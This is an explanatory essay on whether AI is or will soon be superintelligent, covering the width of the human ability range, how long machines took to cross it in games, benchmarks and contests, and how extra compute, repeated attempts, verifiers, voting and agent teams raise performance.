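By a sufficiently favourable yardstick, superintelligence might already have arrived. The economics blogger Noah Smith claims that it has in *Superintelligence is already here, today*. He writes that computers long ago surpassed people at calculation and memorisation, which would have counted as intelligence a century ago. Because those machines were so narrow, people came to reserve the word for what machines still could not do, such as using language and reasoning. AI systems can now do most of that too. In the version Asia Times republished, Smith says that AI "is already superintelligent", though he thinks it would need long-term memory, permanent autonomy, capable robots and an automated supply chain before it could take control from humans.

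Smith admits that AI is "jagged", with people still better at some things, but he does not think this counts against it. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people, and his rabbit has sharper hearing, yet nobody concludes that humans are less intelligent than rabbits.

The comparison is a good reason not to require a superintelligence to win at everything, but it does not show that AI wins at enough to qualify. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses a stricter and more common definition, a system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. AI's lead in recall and calculation, however large, covers only two of those domains, and a system that can do most of what people can do may still not do it better than the best of them. Ngo's standard is further off still, because the machine would have to beat all of humanity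 working together for a year.

One reader of Smith's blog, Noahpinion, proposed a more practical test. If the AI that a scientist has been working with for months were really superintelligent, why would the scientist still be working instead of telling it to do the job? This is a little unfair, because people also supervise colleagues cleverer than themselves, and somebody has to decide what the work is for. But it captures something Smith's examples leave out, which is that a machine can be superhuman at many of the tasks in a job without being able to do the job.

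## How wide is the human range, and how fast have machines crossed it?

The human range on a task is the distance between weak and best human performance. Its width affects how much warning people will get. If the range is narrow, AI could go from useless at a job to better than everyone at it before anyone has adjusted. If it is wide, machines will spend years being good enough to employ but worse than the best people.

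Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI, made the best-known case for a narrow human range in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He complains that people picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein. He instead draws a line that has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end, with the last two almost touching, and extends far to the right of them.

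*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a Slate Star Codex post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, illustrates what this would mean for forecasts. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it could, for all anyone knows, match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

### The argument from similar brains

Yudkowsky's main reason is anatomical. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are minor "engine tweaks". Both differ far more in design from a chimpanzee than from each other.

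He also argues, as AISafety.info does, that evolution left human brains far from the best possible design, noting that people need full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. But this argument is about how much smarter than Einstein a mind could be, and the answer could be "much smarter" whatever the size of the gap between Einstein and the village idiot.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues instead that the human range is wide compared with the space below it. On most tasks, some people have no ability at all, the best are often many times better than the mediocre, and AI has usually taken decades to get from the bottom of the human range to the top. People also differ a lot in other ways despite having nearly identical bodies. For example, the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a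 mile.

The point about the bottom of the range is weaker than it looks, because AI Impacts counts people in comas, who fail at everything, and that would make the range wide on any task. AI Impacts also says that people seem to be spread out between total incapacity and world-champion level, but it gives no data for this impression.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, gives a better reply to the argument from anatomy. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them. If many of them affect the brain, the balance between mutation and selection will leave people with a wide spread of ability. That spread would exist whether the underlying design was easy or nearly impossible to improve, so the similarity of human brains does little to help us predict how fast engineers will progress.

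Her analogy is a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, although some reach hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl. A slow one may just have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix because most of the design work is already done. Getting from the first car that can do two miles per hour to a rocket car takes more like two centuries, so someone building a car from scratch would be wrong to conclude that once it reaches two miles per hour, it will soon be as fast as the best in the yard. Likewise, the cleverest people may be better-made copies of the same design as everyone else.

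Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI surpassed dead people long ago and did not then quickly surpass living ones. One reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed and said her point was that brains can look alike but differ in what matters.

The same reader asked whether computers might also improve quickly by becoming better copies of one design. Grace thought it would be strange for researchers to have a good design but only broken copies of it. Grace's answer was reasonable in 2015, but it looks weaker now that developers have spent years improving language models partly by training larger versions of the same basic design on more data.

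The mutation argument is also a reason not to predict slow progress from human variation. AI Impacts accepts this and says that without knowing where the variation comes from, "we cannot conclude much at all" about the pace of AI.

Alexander thought the mutation argument didn't explain why the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. He suggested that the first gap might not actually be larger. To illustrate, he made up a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If humans are that far beyond other animals, a person can be much less intelligent than Einstein and still be far ahead of any chimpanzee. A project that took five years to reach 20 would then need about 45 more to reach 200 at the same rate. Nobody has a real scale that measures both mice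 and humans.

### How much do people differ at work?

Differences in output are easier to measure than differences in intelligence. For *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), the physicist William Shockley counted publications by staff at research laboratories, including Los Alamos and Brookhaven. According to AI Impacts' summary, the top researchers in a laboratory often published at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were the most numerous.

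Shockley suggested how such large gaps could arise. He listed eight abilities needed to publish a paper, such as finding a good problem, making progress on it, knowing when to stop and writing up the result, and supposed that a scientist's output depends on the product of all eight. Someone who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at each would then publish 1.5⁸, or about 25, times as much.

If he was right, the small difference in brains that Yudkowsky describes is compatible with the large difference in performance that AI Impacts describes. The same multiplication could make AI progress look sudden, because modest gains in every part of a job would multiply into an enormous gain in output. But a machine that cannot do one of the eight steps will publish nothing, so the multiplication could also hold AI back for a long time.

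The gaps are smaller in ordinary jobs. *Individual Differences in Output Variability as a Function of Job Complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) pooled measurements of employees' output and adjusted them for measurement error and selective hiring. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was about 19 per cent of average output in simple jobs, 32 per cent in moderately complex ones and 48 per cent in highly complex ones. At those levels, a worker one standard deviation above average produces about 1.5 times as much as a worker one below average in a simple job, and about 2.8 times as much in a highly complex one. The spread was even larger in sales.

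A standard deviation describes the middle of a group better than its extremes. In *The Best and the Rest* (2012), O'Boyle and Aguinis studied the extremes in 198 samples totaling 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They measured performance by counts such as publications, award nominations and election wins. In nearly all the samples, a power law fitted the results better than a bell curve, meaning a few stars accounted for a large share of the total and most people were below average.

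But counts like these also reflect opportunity. Only a few actors can be nominated for an award each year, and a nomination leads to better parts. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, argued that much of the skew comes from the choice of measures. These counts are good evidence that achievements are very unequal, but weaker evidence that abilities are.

The claim that the best programmers are ten times as productive as the worst rests on weaker evidence. It goes back to a 1968 paper by Sackman, Erikson and Grant, who timed 12 experienced programmers and found differences of up to 28 to 1 between best and worst. The comparison mixed people working under different conditions, and with so few participants, one very slow person could change the ratio greatly. Lutz Prechelt, who later analysed a much larger collection of experiments, called the 28:1 figure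 incorrect and misleading. Programmers clearly differ in productivity, but no particular ratio is well established.

These measurements show that the width of the human range depends on the task and on how researchers measure performance. AI Impacts notes that in one Putnam competition, an undergraduate mathematics contest, a third of the entrants scored nothing while one scored 100, and most entrants were already good at mathematics. The measurements can't show that the human range is wide compared with the range of ability below it, because they rely on tasks that other animals can't do, such as publishing papers and writing programs.

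### Measuring the distance in chess

Chess has the best scale for comparing the human range with what lies above it. Players have Elo ratings, which go up when they win and down when they lose. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score in a game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players each expect 0.5. A player who is 400 points ahead expects 10/11, or about 0.91. As Yudkowsky notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), only the gap matters, so a lead of 400 points should be worth the same among beginners as among champions.

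In Shah and colleagues' example of superhuman performance, a program is rated 3643, which is 761 points above the human record of 2882. Dividing that gap by 400 gives about 1.90, and 10 to the power of −1.90 is about 0.0125. The program's expected score is therefore 1/1.0125, or about 98.8 per cent. The expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it differs from the chance of winning. A program that won 976 games out of 1,000 and drew the other 24 would score exactly 98.8 per cent.

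On the chess rating scale, the human range is nearly three times as wide as the gap between the best human and the best program. A beginner has a rating of about 800, which is 2,082 points below the human record. The rating formula predicts that the beginner would score about one point in 160,000 games against the best human, though nobody has tested the formula at such extremes.

Elo can also help explain why machines took so long to cross that range. Yudkowsky observes that each doubling of computing power lets a given chess program search deeper by about the same amount, which seems to add about the same number of Elo points. Computers sped up exponentially for decades, so even with no improvement in software, chess programs would have gained points at a fairly constant rate. Better software added more. By Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points higher than Deep Blue,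 which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, while using about a fifth of the computing power.

### Six crossings

AI Impacts has timed how long machines took to go from beginner to top human level at six tasks:

| Task | Beginner level | Top level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 800 Elo (1957) | Highest human rating (2006) | 49 |
| Go | 30 kyu, the lowest rank (by 1987) | Ke Jie, the top-ranked player (2017) | Over 30 |
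| English draughts | Novice player (about 1956) | Marion Tinsley, the world champion (1994) | About 38 |
| StarCraft | Someone who has just learned the game (1998) | A strong professional (2018) | About 20 |
| ImageNet pictures | Median of five untrained people (2012) | Better of two trained people (2015) | 3 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | None; just below expert level (1996) | Eye specialists (2016) | 20 |

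In the chess figure, from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the end date is more reliable than the start date. In 2006 the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, above any human before or since. The start date comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who apparently gave no source for it. If both dates are right, programs gained about 43 points a year while they were within the human range. From 2006 to 2020, the best rating rose to 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year. Progress did not noticeably slow down or speed up when programs passed the best humans, though the comparison is rough because the early and late ratings come from different sources.

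*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) starts from informed guesses about programs that rarely played in rated tournaments. Its end point is May 2017, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in a three-game match.

Go programs had been improving gradually for decades before AlphaGo made a big leap. Alexander had used Go as an example of a sudden crossing, because no program had beaten a professional in a fair game by September 2015, and AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 the following March. Grace's evidence on Go and other games persuaded him that crossings are usually slow. Some of AlphaGo's leap came from spending more on hardware. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, programs at an event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, whereas AlphaGo used 1,202 processors in a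 match in October 2015.

The top levels in the other two games are less certain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* puts the end of the crossing in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with Tinsley before he withdrew because of pancreatic cancer. Chinook won the title, but the draws showed only that it was about as good as Tinsley. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, ends the crossing with the victory of DeepMind's AlphaStar over MaNa, a professional who was about 13th in that year's championship standings. Korzekwa's starting point comes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs and is for the original 1998 game, while AlphaStar played the sequel. He also notes that AlphaStar compares less well with people if it is not allowed to issue commands faster than they can.

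The only fast crossing was on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) compares programs with people, each given five guesses at a picture's category. The five untrained people, who were AI Impacts researchers and their friends, had a median error rate of 19 per cent. The better of the two trained people, who had practised on a few hundred pictures, had an error rate of 5.1 per cent on a sample of 1,500. The winning program in 2012 had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, and by 2015 the best program had reached 4.5 per cent.

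The human figure comes from a sample of 1,500 pictures and has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the program's lead in 2015 could have been luck. Karlsson's *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* describes a later study that allowed several correct labels per picture and separated broad categories from fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog. In that study, the median human scored 99 per cent and the best program 95 per cent. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) likewise reports that people still outperformed these models in real-world use. Programs did cross the human range on the benchmark in three years, but they may not have overtaken people at recognising pictures in general.

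Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina, and this task has no beginner level. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out that researchers test some systems only against experts. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson averages the results of 14 specialists, who caught 82 per cent of cases and cleared 95 per cent of healthy eyes. A 1996 program scored 88 and 84 per cent on these measures. In 2016 a Google program scored 97.5 and 93.4 per cent, which Johnson counts as expert level. She says that reaching it took about ten years, although her dates are twenty years apart.

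Good performance in one study does not guarantee good performance elsewhere. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven programs on 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans. The programs caught between 51 and 86 per cent of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

Machines crossed the human range on ImageNet quickly partly because the two ends of that range are close together. Nobody spends a lifetime learning ImageNet's categories, but many thousands of people have spent a lifetime learning chess, and the record holder is the best of them. This is only part of the explanation, because at 43 points a year, machines would still have taken about 16 years to go from the level of an average chess player (1500) to that of a professional (2200).

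The choice of tasks also makes machines look slow to cross the human range. AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its examples are board games and that it has not properly investigated arithmetic, where machines passed people very quickly. A reader of Alexander's blog pointed out that people hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance, and not for tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

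### Language models in human contests

General-purpose language models have crossed parts of the human range much faster. The MATH benchmark, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, has human reference points, as ImageNet does. Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) reported that a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40 per cent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90. Google's Minerva model reached 50 per cent in June 2022. In September 2024 OpenAI reported about 95 per cent for o1, on a sample of the problems. Models therefore went from just above the student's score to above the medallist's in a little over two years, though each of these human scores comes from only one person.

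The olympiad itself is a much harder test, and its human results are better. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits, scoring 35 points out of 42. The contest's markers graded DeepMind's answers, and former medallists graded OpenAI's. Of the 630 students who took part, 67 scored at least 35 and won gold medals, and five of them had full marks. The models matched roughly the top tenth of a very select group, but were not yet superhuman.

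Programming contests show most clearly how fast machines have moved through the human range, because entrants have ratings similar to Elo. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI estimated its models' ratings on the contest site Codeforces. It put GPT-4o, released in May 2024, at 808, better than 11 per cent of human competitors. It put o3, announced that December, at 2724, better than 99.8 per cent of them. Chess programs took more than four decades to gain as many points, although points on the two scales are not exactly equivalent.

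The best human on Codeforces had a rating of just over 4,000, almost 1,300 points above o3. Under the Elo formula, that gap makes the human a favourite by more than a thousand to one. The best people are so far ahead of the merely excellent that a machine can beat nearly everyone and still have a large part of the human range left to cross.

Models covered much of the remaining distance in 2025. At the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, OpenAI's 2024 entry had ranked around the middle of the field, and its 2025 entry outscored all but five of 330 students. In September, at the world finals of the ICPC, the main university contest, the best of 139 human teams solved 11 of the 12 problems, while OpenAI's system solved all 12 and Google's solved 10. OpenAI's result was superhuman by this report's standard, even against teams of three, but it came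 from only one set of problems, and OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it used.

Results were less one-sided on open-ended problems. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won a ten-hour contest in Tokyo in July 2025, and OpenAI's model came second. Entrants had to find the best solution they could to a problem with no known perfect answer.

Professional examinations are harder to interpret because they exist to decide who may practise, not to find the best practitioner. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it said the model had scored around the 90th percentile on the American bar exam for lawyers. One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?* reports a later recalculation that compared the same answers with a different group of people and put the model at the 69th percentile overall, and at the 48th among people who passed. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) found that leading models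 scored almost 80 per cent on mock papers for the final exam for chartered financial analysts, enough to pass comfortably. But a pass mark is only one point in the human range, and neither result shows how the models compare with the best lawyers or analysts.

### Do the old cases still guide forecasts?

Machines took decades to cross the human range in chess, Go and draughts, but only a few years to cross it on contest problems in school-level mathematics and competitive programming.

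Faster growth in compute probably explains some of this. Suppose compute doubled every 18 months while chess programs were crossing the human range, and quadruples every year for modern systems. Modern systems then get three times as many doublings a year, so if each doubling helped as much as it did in chess, a 49-year crossing would take about 16 years. The recent crossings took much less time than that.

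Training on human writing explains more. A chess program in 1957 had to work out good moves from rules its programmers wrote, whereas a language model starts with an enormous record of how people solve problems. That record should get a model to an ordinary human level quickly but help less near the top, where there are fewer examples. Computers can also often check the answers to contest problems, so developers can train a model on its own successful attempts. Forecasts should therefore allow more time for models to cross the human range in jobs where success is slow or expensive to check.

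Driving suggests that machines may not cross the human range quickly in every task. Alexander thought in 2017 that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers. They already had better reflexes than people and never got lost, but they coped badly with ice or animals on the road. A system can stay within the human range overall for years if some of its abilities are far above that range and others are far below it.

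Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from the apparent level of a village idiot to that of Einstein. He added that this had still taken less than 7 per cent (about five years) of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1. He did not withdraw the claim that there is a great deal of room above Einstein, and the crossing times do not test that claim.

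The board games are still useful evidence against the most extreme forecast, in which AI goes from the village idiot to Einstein overnight. None of the six crossings that AI Impacts timed took less than three years, and even the language models took many months and several generations. But the board games are a poor guide to how many years the next crossing will take. Better guides are how fast systems are improving on the task and how far the best person is above the merely good ones.

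## What does a machine gain by pooling compute?

Growth in compute is one likely reason language models crossed the human range faster than chess programs did. Compute grows when builders add faster parts, more parts or better links between them, and machines look far ahead of brains on all three. In the passage from *Superintelligence* that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom says neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs about two billion steps, ten million times as many. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, while light travels at 300 million. A computer can also be as large as a warehouse, which leaves room for more parts.

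Bostrom estimates how much larger than a brain a machine can be and still work as one unit. If any two parts must be able to exchange a question and an answer within 10 milliseconds, a signal has 5 milliseconds to travel each way. A nerve signal covers 0.6 metres in that time. A sphere 0.6 metres across has a volume of (π/6) × 0.6³, or about 0.11 cubic metres, which is Bostrom's limit for a brain. His limit for an electronic system is 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet. That figure is consistent with signals travelling at roughly 70 per cent of the speed of light, which is typical of cables. At full light speed, the volume would be about three times larger.

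Distance alone does not stop a warehouse full of chips from working on one problem. A signal in a cable crosses a 500-metre data centre in about 2.5 microseconds, while a nerve signal takes about a millisecond to cross a brain. Network equipment adds delays.

### How much computation does a brain do?

The factor of ten million compares one neuron with one processor, so it is a poor guide to how whole systems compare. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses, the junctions between neurons, each second. A processor core that does one operation per step completes only 2 × 10⁹ operations a second. Each neuron is slow, but so many work at once that the brain's total is at least 5,000 times the core's.

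Carlsmith's main method builds on this count. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations, a computer needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second to do what the brain does. Among other checks on this range, he scaled up from the computation used by software that can already do the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina. He also set an upper limit by calculating how much computation the brain's energy supply could support. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough, and less than 10 per cent likely that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

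In 2024, xAI opened a data centre in Memphis with about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use, so together they do about 10²⁰. By Carlsmith's central estimate, that matches the computing power of 100,000 brains. The bottom of his range makes it ten million brains, while a figure of 10²¹ operations a second per brain makes it a tenth of one. Newer data centres have a few times more chips, but that difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain.

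A brain-sized computation also needs memory as well as arithmetic. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the roughly 10,000 terabytes needed to store every connection strength in a simulated brain, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at each time step. The 100,000 chips in Memphis have about 8,000 terabytes of fast memory between them, slightly too little for one brain by that measure. A more efficient simulation would need less memory, but the answer depends heavily on which resource runs out first.

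The largest gap is in software. A single H100 already meets Carlsmith's central estimate, yet no single chip can do everything a person can. That could be because his estimate is too low or the chip has too little memory, but he warned from the start that his numbers assume the right software, which may be very hard to create. The numbers make it plausible that hardware no longer rules out human-level AI, but they can't be used to predict when anyone will build it.

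*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares the speed of transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with that of neurons, which fire about a hundred times. Even if the work of one neural spike took 1,000 transistor steps in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. The supplement presents this as a bound on what is physically possible, not a prediction. The argument concerns steps that must happen in sequence, and brains can do few of these per second. As Bostrom points out, anything a brain does in under a second can use little more than a hundred of them. To get the full speed, though, someone would have to build circuits for every neuron at once and keep them all supplied with data, which is not how present AI chips work.

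### Why a thousand processors are not a thousand times as fast

Builders can add processors much more easily than they can make each one faster, but adding processors helps only with work that they can share. Suppose a job takes one processor one hour, and a share f of it can be split evenly among n processors. The rest has to happen in order. The job then takes (1 − f) + f/n hours, so the speed-up is

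S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, describes how the serial part of a job limits the speed-up from adding processors. If 90 per cent of the work can run in parallel, 10 processors give a speed-up of about 5.3, 100 give 9.2 and 1,000 give 9.9. The speed-up can't exceed 10, however many processors are used, because the serial tenth of a one-hour job still takes six minutes.

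Sotala uses Amdahl's law to warn that several orders of magnitude more computing power might make a mind only modestly faster. He also gives the standard reply, from John Gustafson, that people with bigger computers usually take on bigger problems, and that mostly the parallel part grows. A thousand processors that spend six minutes on serial work and 54 minutes on parallel work do in one hour what would take a single processor about 900 hours. This gain comes from doing a much larger job, and the original job would not finish 900 times sooner.

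Faster processors and more processors are separate advantages. A mind that runs 10 per cent faster gains more than a month of thinking time every year, whatever it is thinking about, but a mind with ten times as many processors gains a lot on some problems and nothing on others. Sotala suggests that the extra processing power might work like a larger working memory, allowing more trains of thought at once and more considerations in each decision.

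### Thinking for longer

Inference compute is the compute a trained system uses while it works on a problem. The most direct way for a language model to use more of it is to write more before answering. The model produces text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. Because every token depends on the ones before it, long reasoning is serial, and extra chips can speed it up only so far.

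OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, compared it with GPT-4o on the AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics exam. GPT-4o, which answered with little reasoning, solved 12 per cent of the problems, while o1, which first wrote long chains of reasoning, solved 74 per cent. Part of that gain came from training o1 to reason, but o1's accuracy also rose as it spent more compute on each problem. Each doubling of compute added roughly the same number of percentage points.

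Within a year such models could reason for much longer. OpenAI's entry for the 2025 mathematical olympiad worked through two sessions of four and a half hours and, according to The Decoder, reasoned consistently for hours at a time. How long a model can usefully reason depends partly on how fast its errors build up.

### Trying many times

Independent attempts are the easiest way to use many chips, because the copies do not need to talk to each other. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. So the chance that at least one succeeds is

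1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99 per cent chance in 228 attempts. The average of this chance over a set of problems is called coverage.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed how much repeated attempts can help. The researchers gave an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, real bugs from software projects whose own tests could show whether a repair worked. The model fixed 15.9 per cent of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250. The best system of the time, which used a stronger model, fixed 43 per cent in a single attempt.

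Across whole benchmarks, coverage usually grows more slowly than the formula would give for a model with the same average score. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as in the formula. But benchmarks contain many problems that the model has only a tiny chance of solving in one attempt, and after many attempts these make up most of the problems still unsolved.

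Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model has a 4 per cent chance per attempt of solving each problem in half of a set, and never solves the rest because it always makes the same mistake on them. Its average score is again 2 per cent. After 100 attempts, its coverage is only 49 per cent, and it can never exceed 50 per cent, because repeated attempts make up for bad luck but not for an error that every copy shares.

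### Knowing which attempt is right

Coverage is useful only to someone who can find the correct attempt. Whatever does this job is a verifier: a set of software tests, a proof checker, another model or a person. If the verifier accepts every correct answer but also lets through a share a of the wrong ones, the fraction of accepted answers that are correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)a)

If 2 per cent of a machine's attempts are correct, and its verifier accepts every correct answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones, only 29 per cent of accepted answers are correct on average. More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't change this percentage. Reducing the share of wrong answers it accepts to 0.1 per cent would raise the figure to 95 per cent. On hard problems, improving the verifier can therefore help more than adding compute.

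In *Inference Scaling fLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested repeated sampling on two programming benchmarks. The benchmarks' own tests missed some bugs, and weaker models wrote more of the faulty programs that passed. However many times a weaker model was resampled, it could not match the accuracy of a sufficiently strong model's single attempt. If shipping a faulty program is also harmful, the best number of attempts could be below ten.

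When there is no verifier, a common substitute is to take the most popular answer. The mathematics is older than computers: the Marquis de Condorcet worked it out for juries in 1785. Suppose 11 voters choose between a right and a wrong answer, and each is independently right with probability p. The majority is right if at least six of them are, which happens with probability

Σ C(11, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 6 to 11

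where C(11, i) is the number of ways to choose i voters from 11. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 75 per cent of the time. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 25 per cent of the time. With 101 voters these become about 98 and 2 per cent. Voting strengthens whichever way the voters already lean.

Taking a majority vote over many answers from a model can raise accuracy from 60 to 75 per cent on questions it usually gets right, and lower it from 40 to 25 per cent on questions it usually gets wrong. If a test has equal numbers of each, voting leaves the average score at 50 per cent. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) found real tasks on which accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes increased, because the extra votes helped on easy questions and hurt on hard ones.

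Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, because the wrong votes are split and the right answer can win with well under half the total. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang and colleagues sampled 40 solutions to each of a set of school mathematics problems and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from about 56 to 74 per cent. On the AIME, a vote among 64 of o1's attempts raised its score from 74 to 83 per cent. When OpenAI used a trained scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts, the score rose to 93 per cent.

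The gains from more attempts do not continue indefinitely. Brown and colleagues found that with 10,000 attempts per mathematics problem, at least one attempt was correct on more than 95 per cent of problems. But voting and learned scoring, which select one answer from the attempts, levelled off after a few hundred attempts and often failed to pick the correct answer.

Condorcet's formula also assumes that voters err independently. This is a bad assumption for copies of one model, because a thousand copies that share a misconception amount to one voter on any question it affects. The assumption is doubtful even for different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard's questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

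### The Erdős runs

Mathematics is an unusually clean test of pooled compute because software can check a proof almost perfectly. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A separate program then checked that the proof was valid and proved exactly the right statement.

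In the main test, each of five models had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model then awaiting release, solved 2 of the 68. The other four, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom also ran many more attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, and over all of them it solved five problems:

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
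|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others, together | 0 of 172 | – |

The 14 successes fell on only five problems. If every problem had been equally hard, they would have been spread across about 13. With few exceptions, Astra either solved a problem fairly reliably or failed every attempt at it. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this pattern, and it explains why a 3 per cent score on the first attempt didn't turn into high coverage after several attempts.

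Extra compute did help with problems of middling difficulty. Problems 548 and 571 were each solved in only one of three attempts, so a single attempt at either would probably have failed. Four of the 14 successes cost more than the $300 limit, which suggests that longer work helped too. But the cost per problem rose steeply. The main run solved two problems for roughly $20,000, while all the attempts together solved five for over $220,000. Some of the extra money went on solving the same problems again, so a team that only wanted new solutions could have spent less on each. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, the research institute that ran the tests, also cautions that the extra attempts were unsystematic, with different budgets and set-ups.

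Running several attempts at once can save time even on a problem the model always solves. On problem 74, the six successful attempts took between 5 and 19 hours and averaged about 11. Someone who started six copies together and stopped when the first one finished would have had the answer in 5 hours. That would have cost about $430, compared with an average of $159 for one attempt.

The copies were not fully independent. On a first look, Bloom and Adamczewski thought that the six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, and that both disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same. The 172 failures also do not show that Astra cannot solve the other 56 problems. If Astra had a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would need about 34 attempts for an even chance of a solution, and it made only two to five attempts at each of these problems.

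A proof can become much longer when it is written for a strict verifier. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its written proof ran to 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. A model might therefore find a correct argument, but the money could run out before the argument is in a form the checker accepts.

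### Teams of agents

Copies can also divide a problem among themselves. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four. It tested 260 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. Each team had the same total compute budget as the single agent, so each member had less.

The teams were organised in four ways. Independent agents worked alone, and a final step joined their answers. In centralised teams, one agent assigned the work and combined the results. In decentralised teams, all the agents debated. Hybrid teams had a leader and some direct discussion. The table gives the average share of tasks that each kind of system completed.

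| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team's change from single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | −15% |
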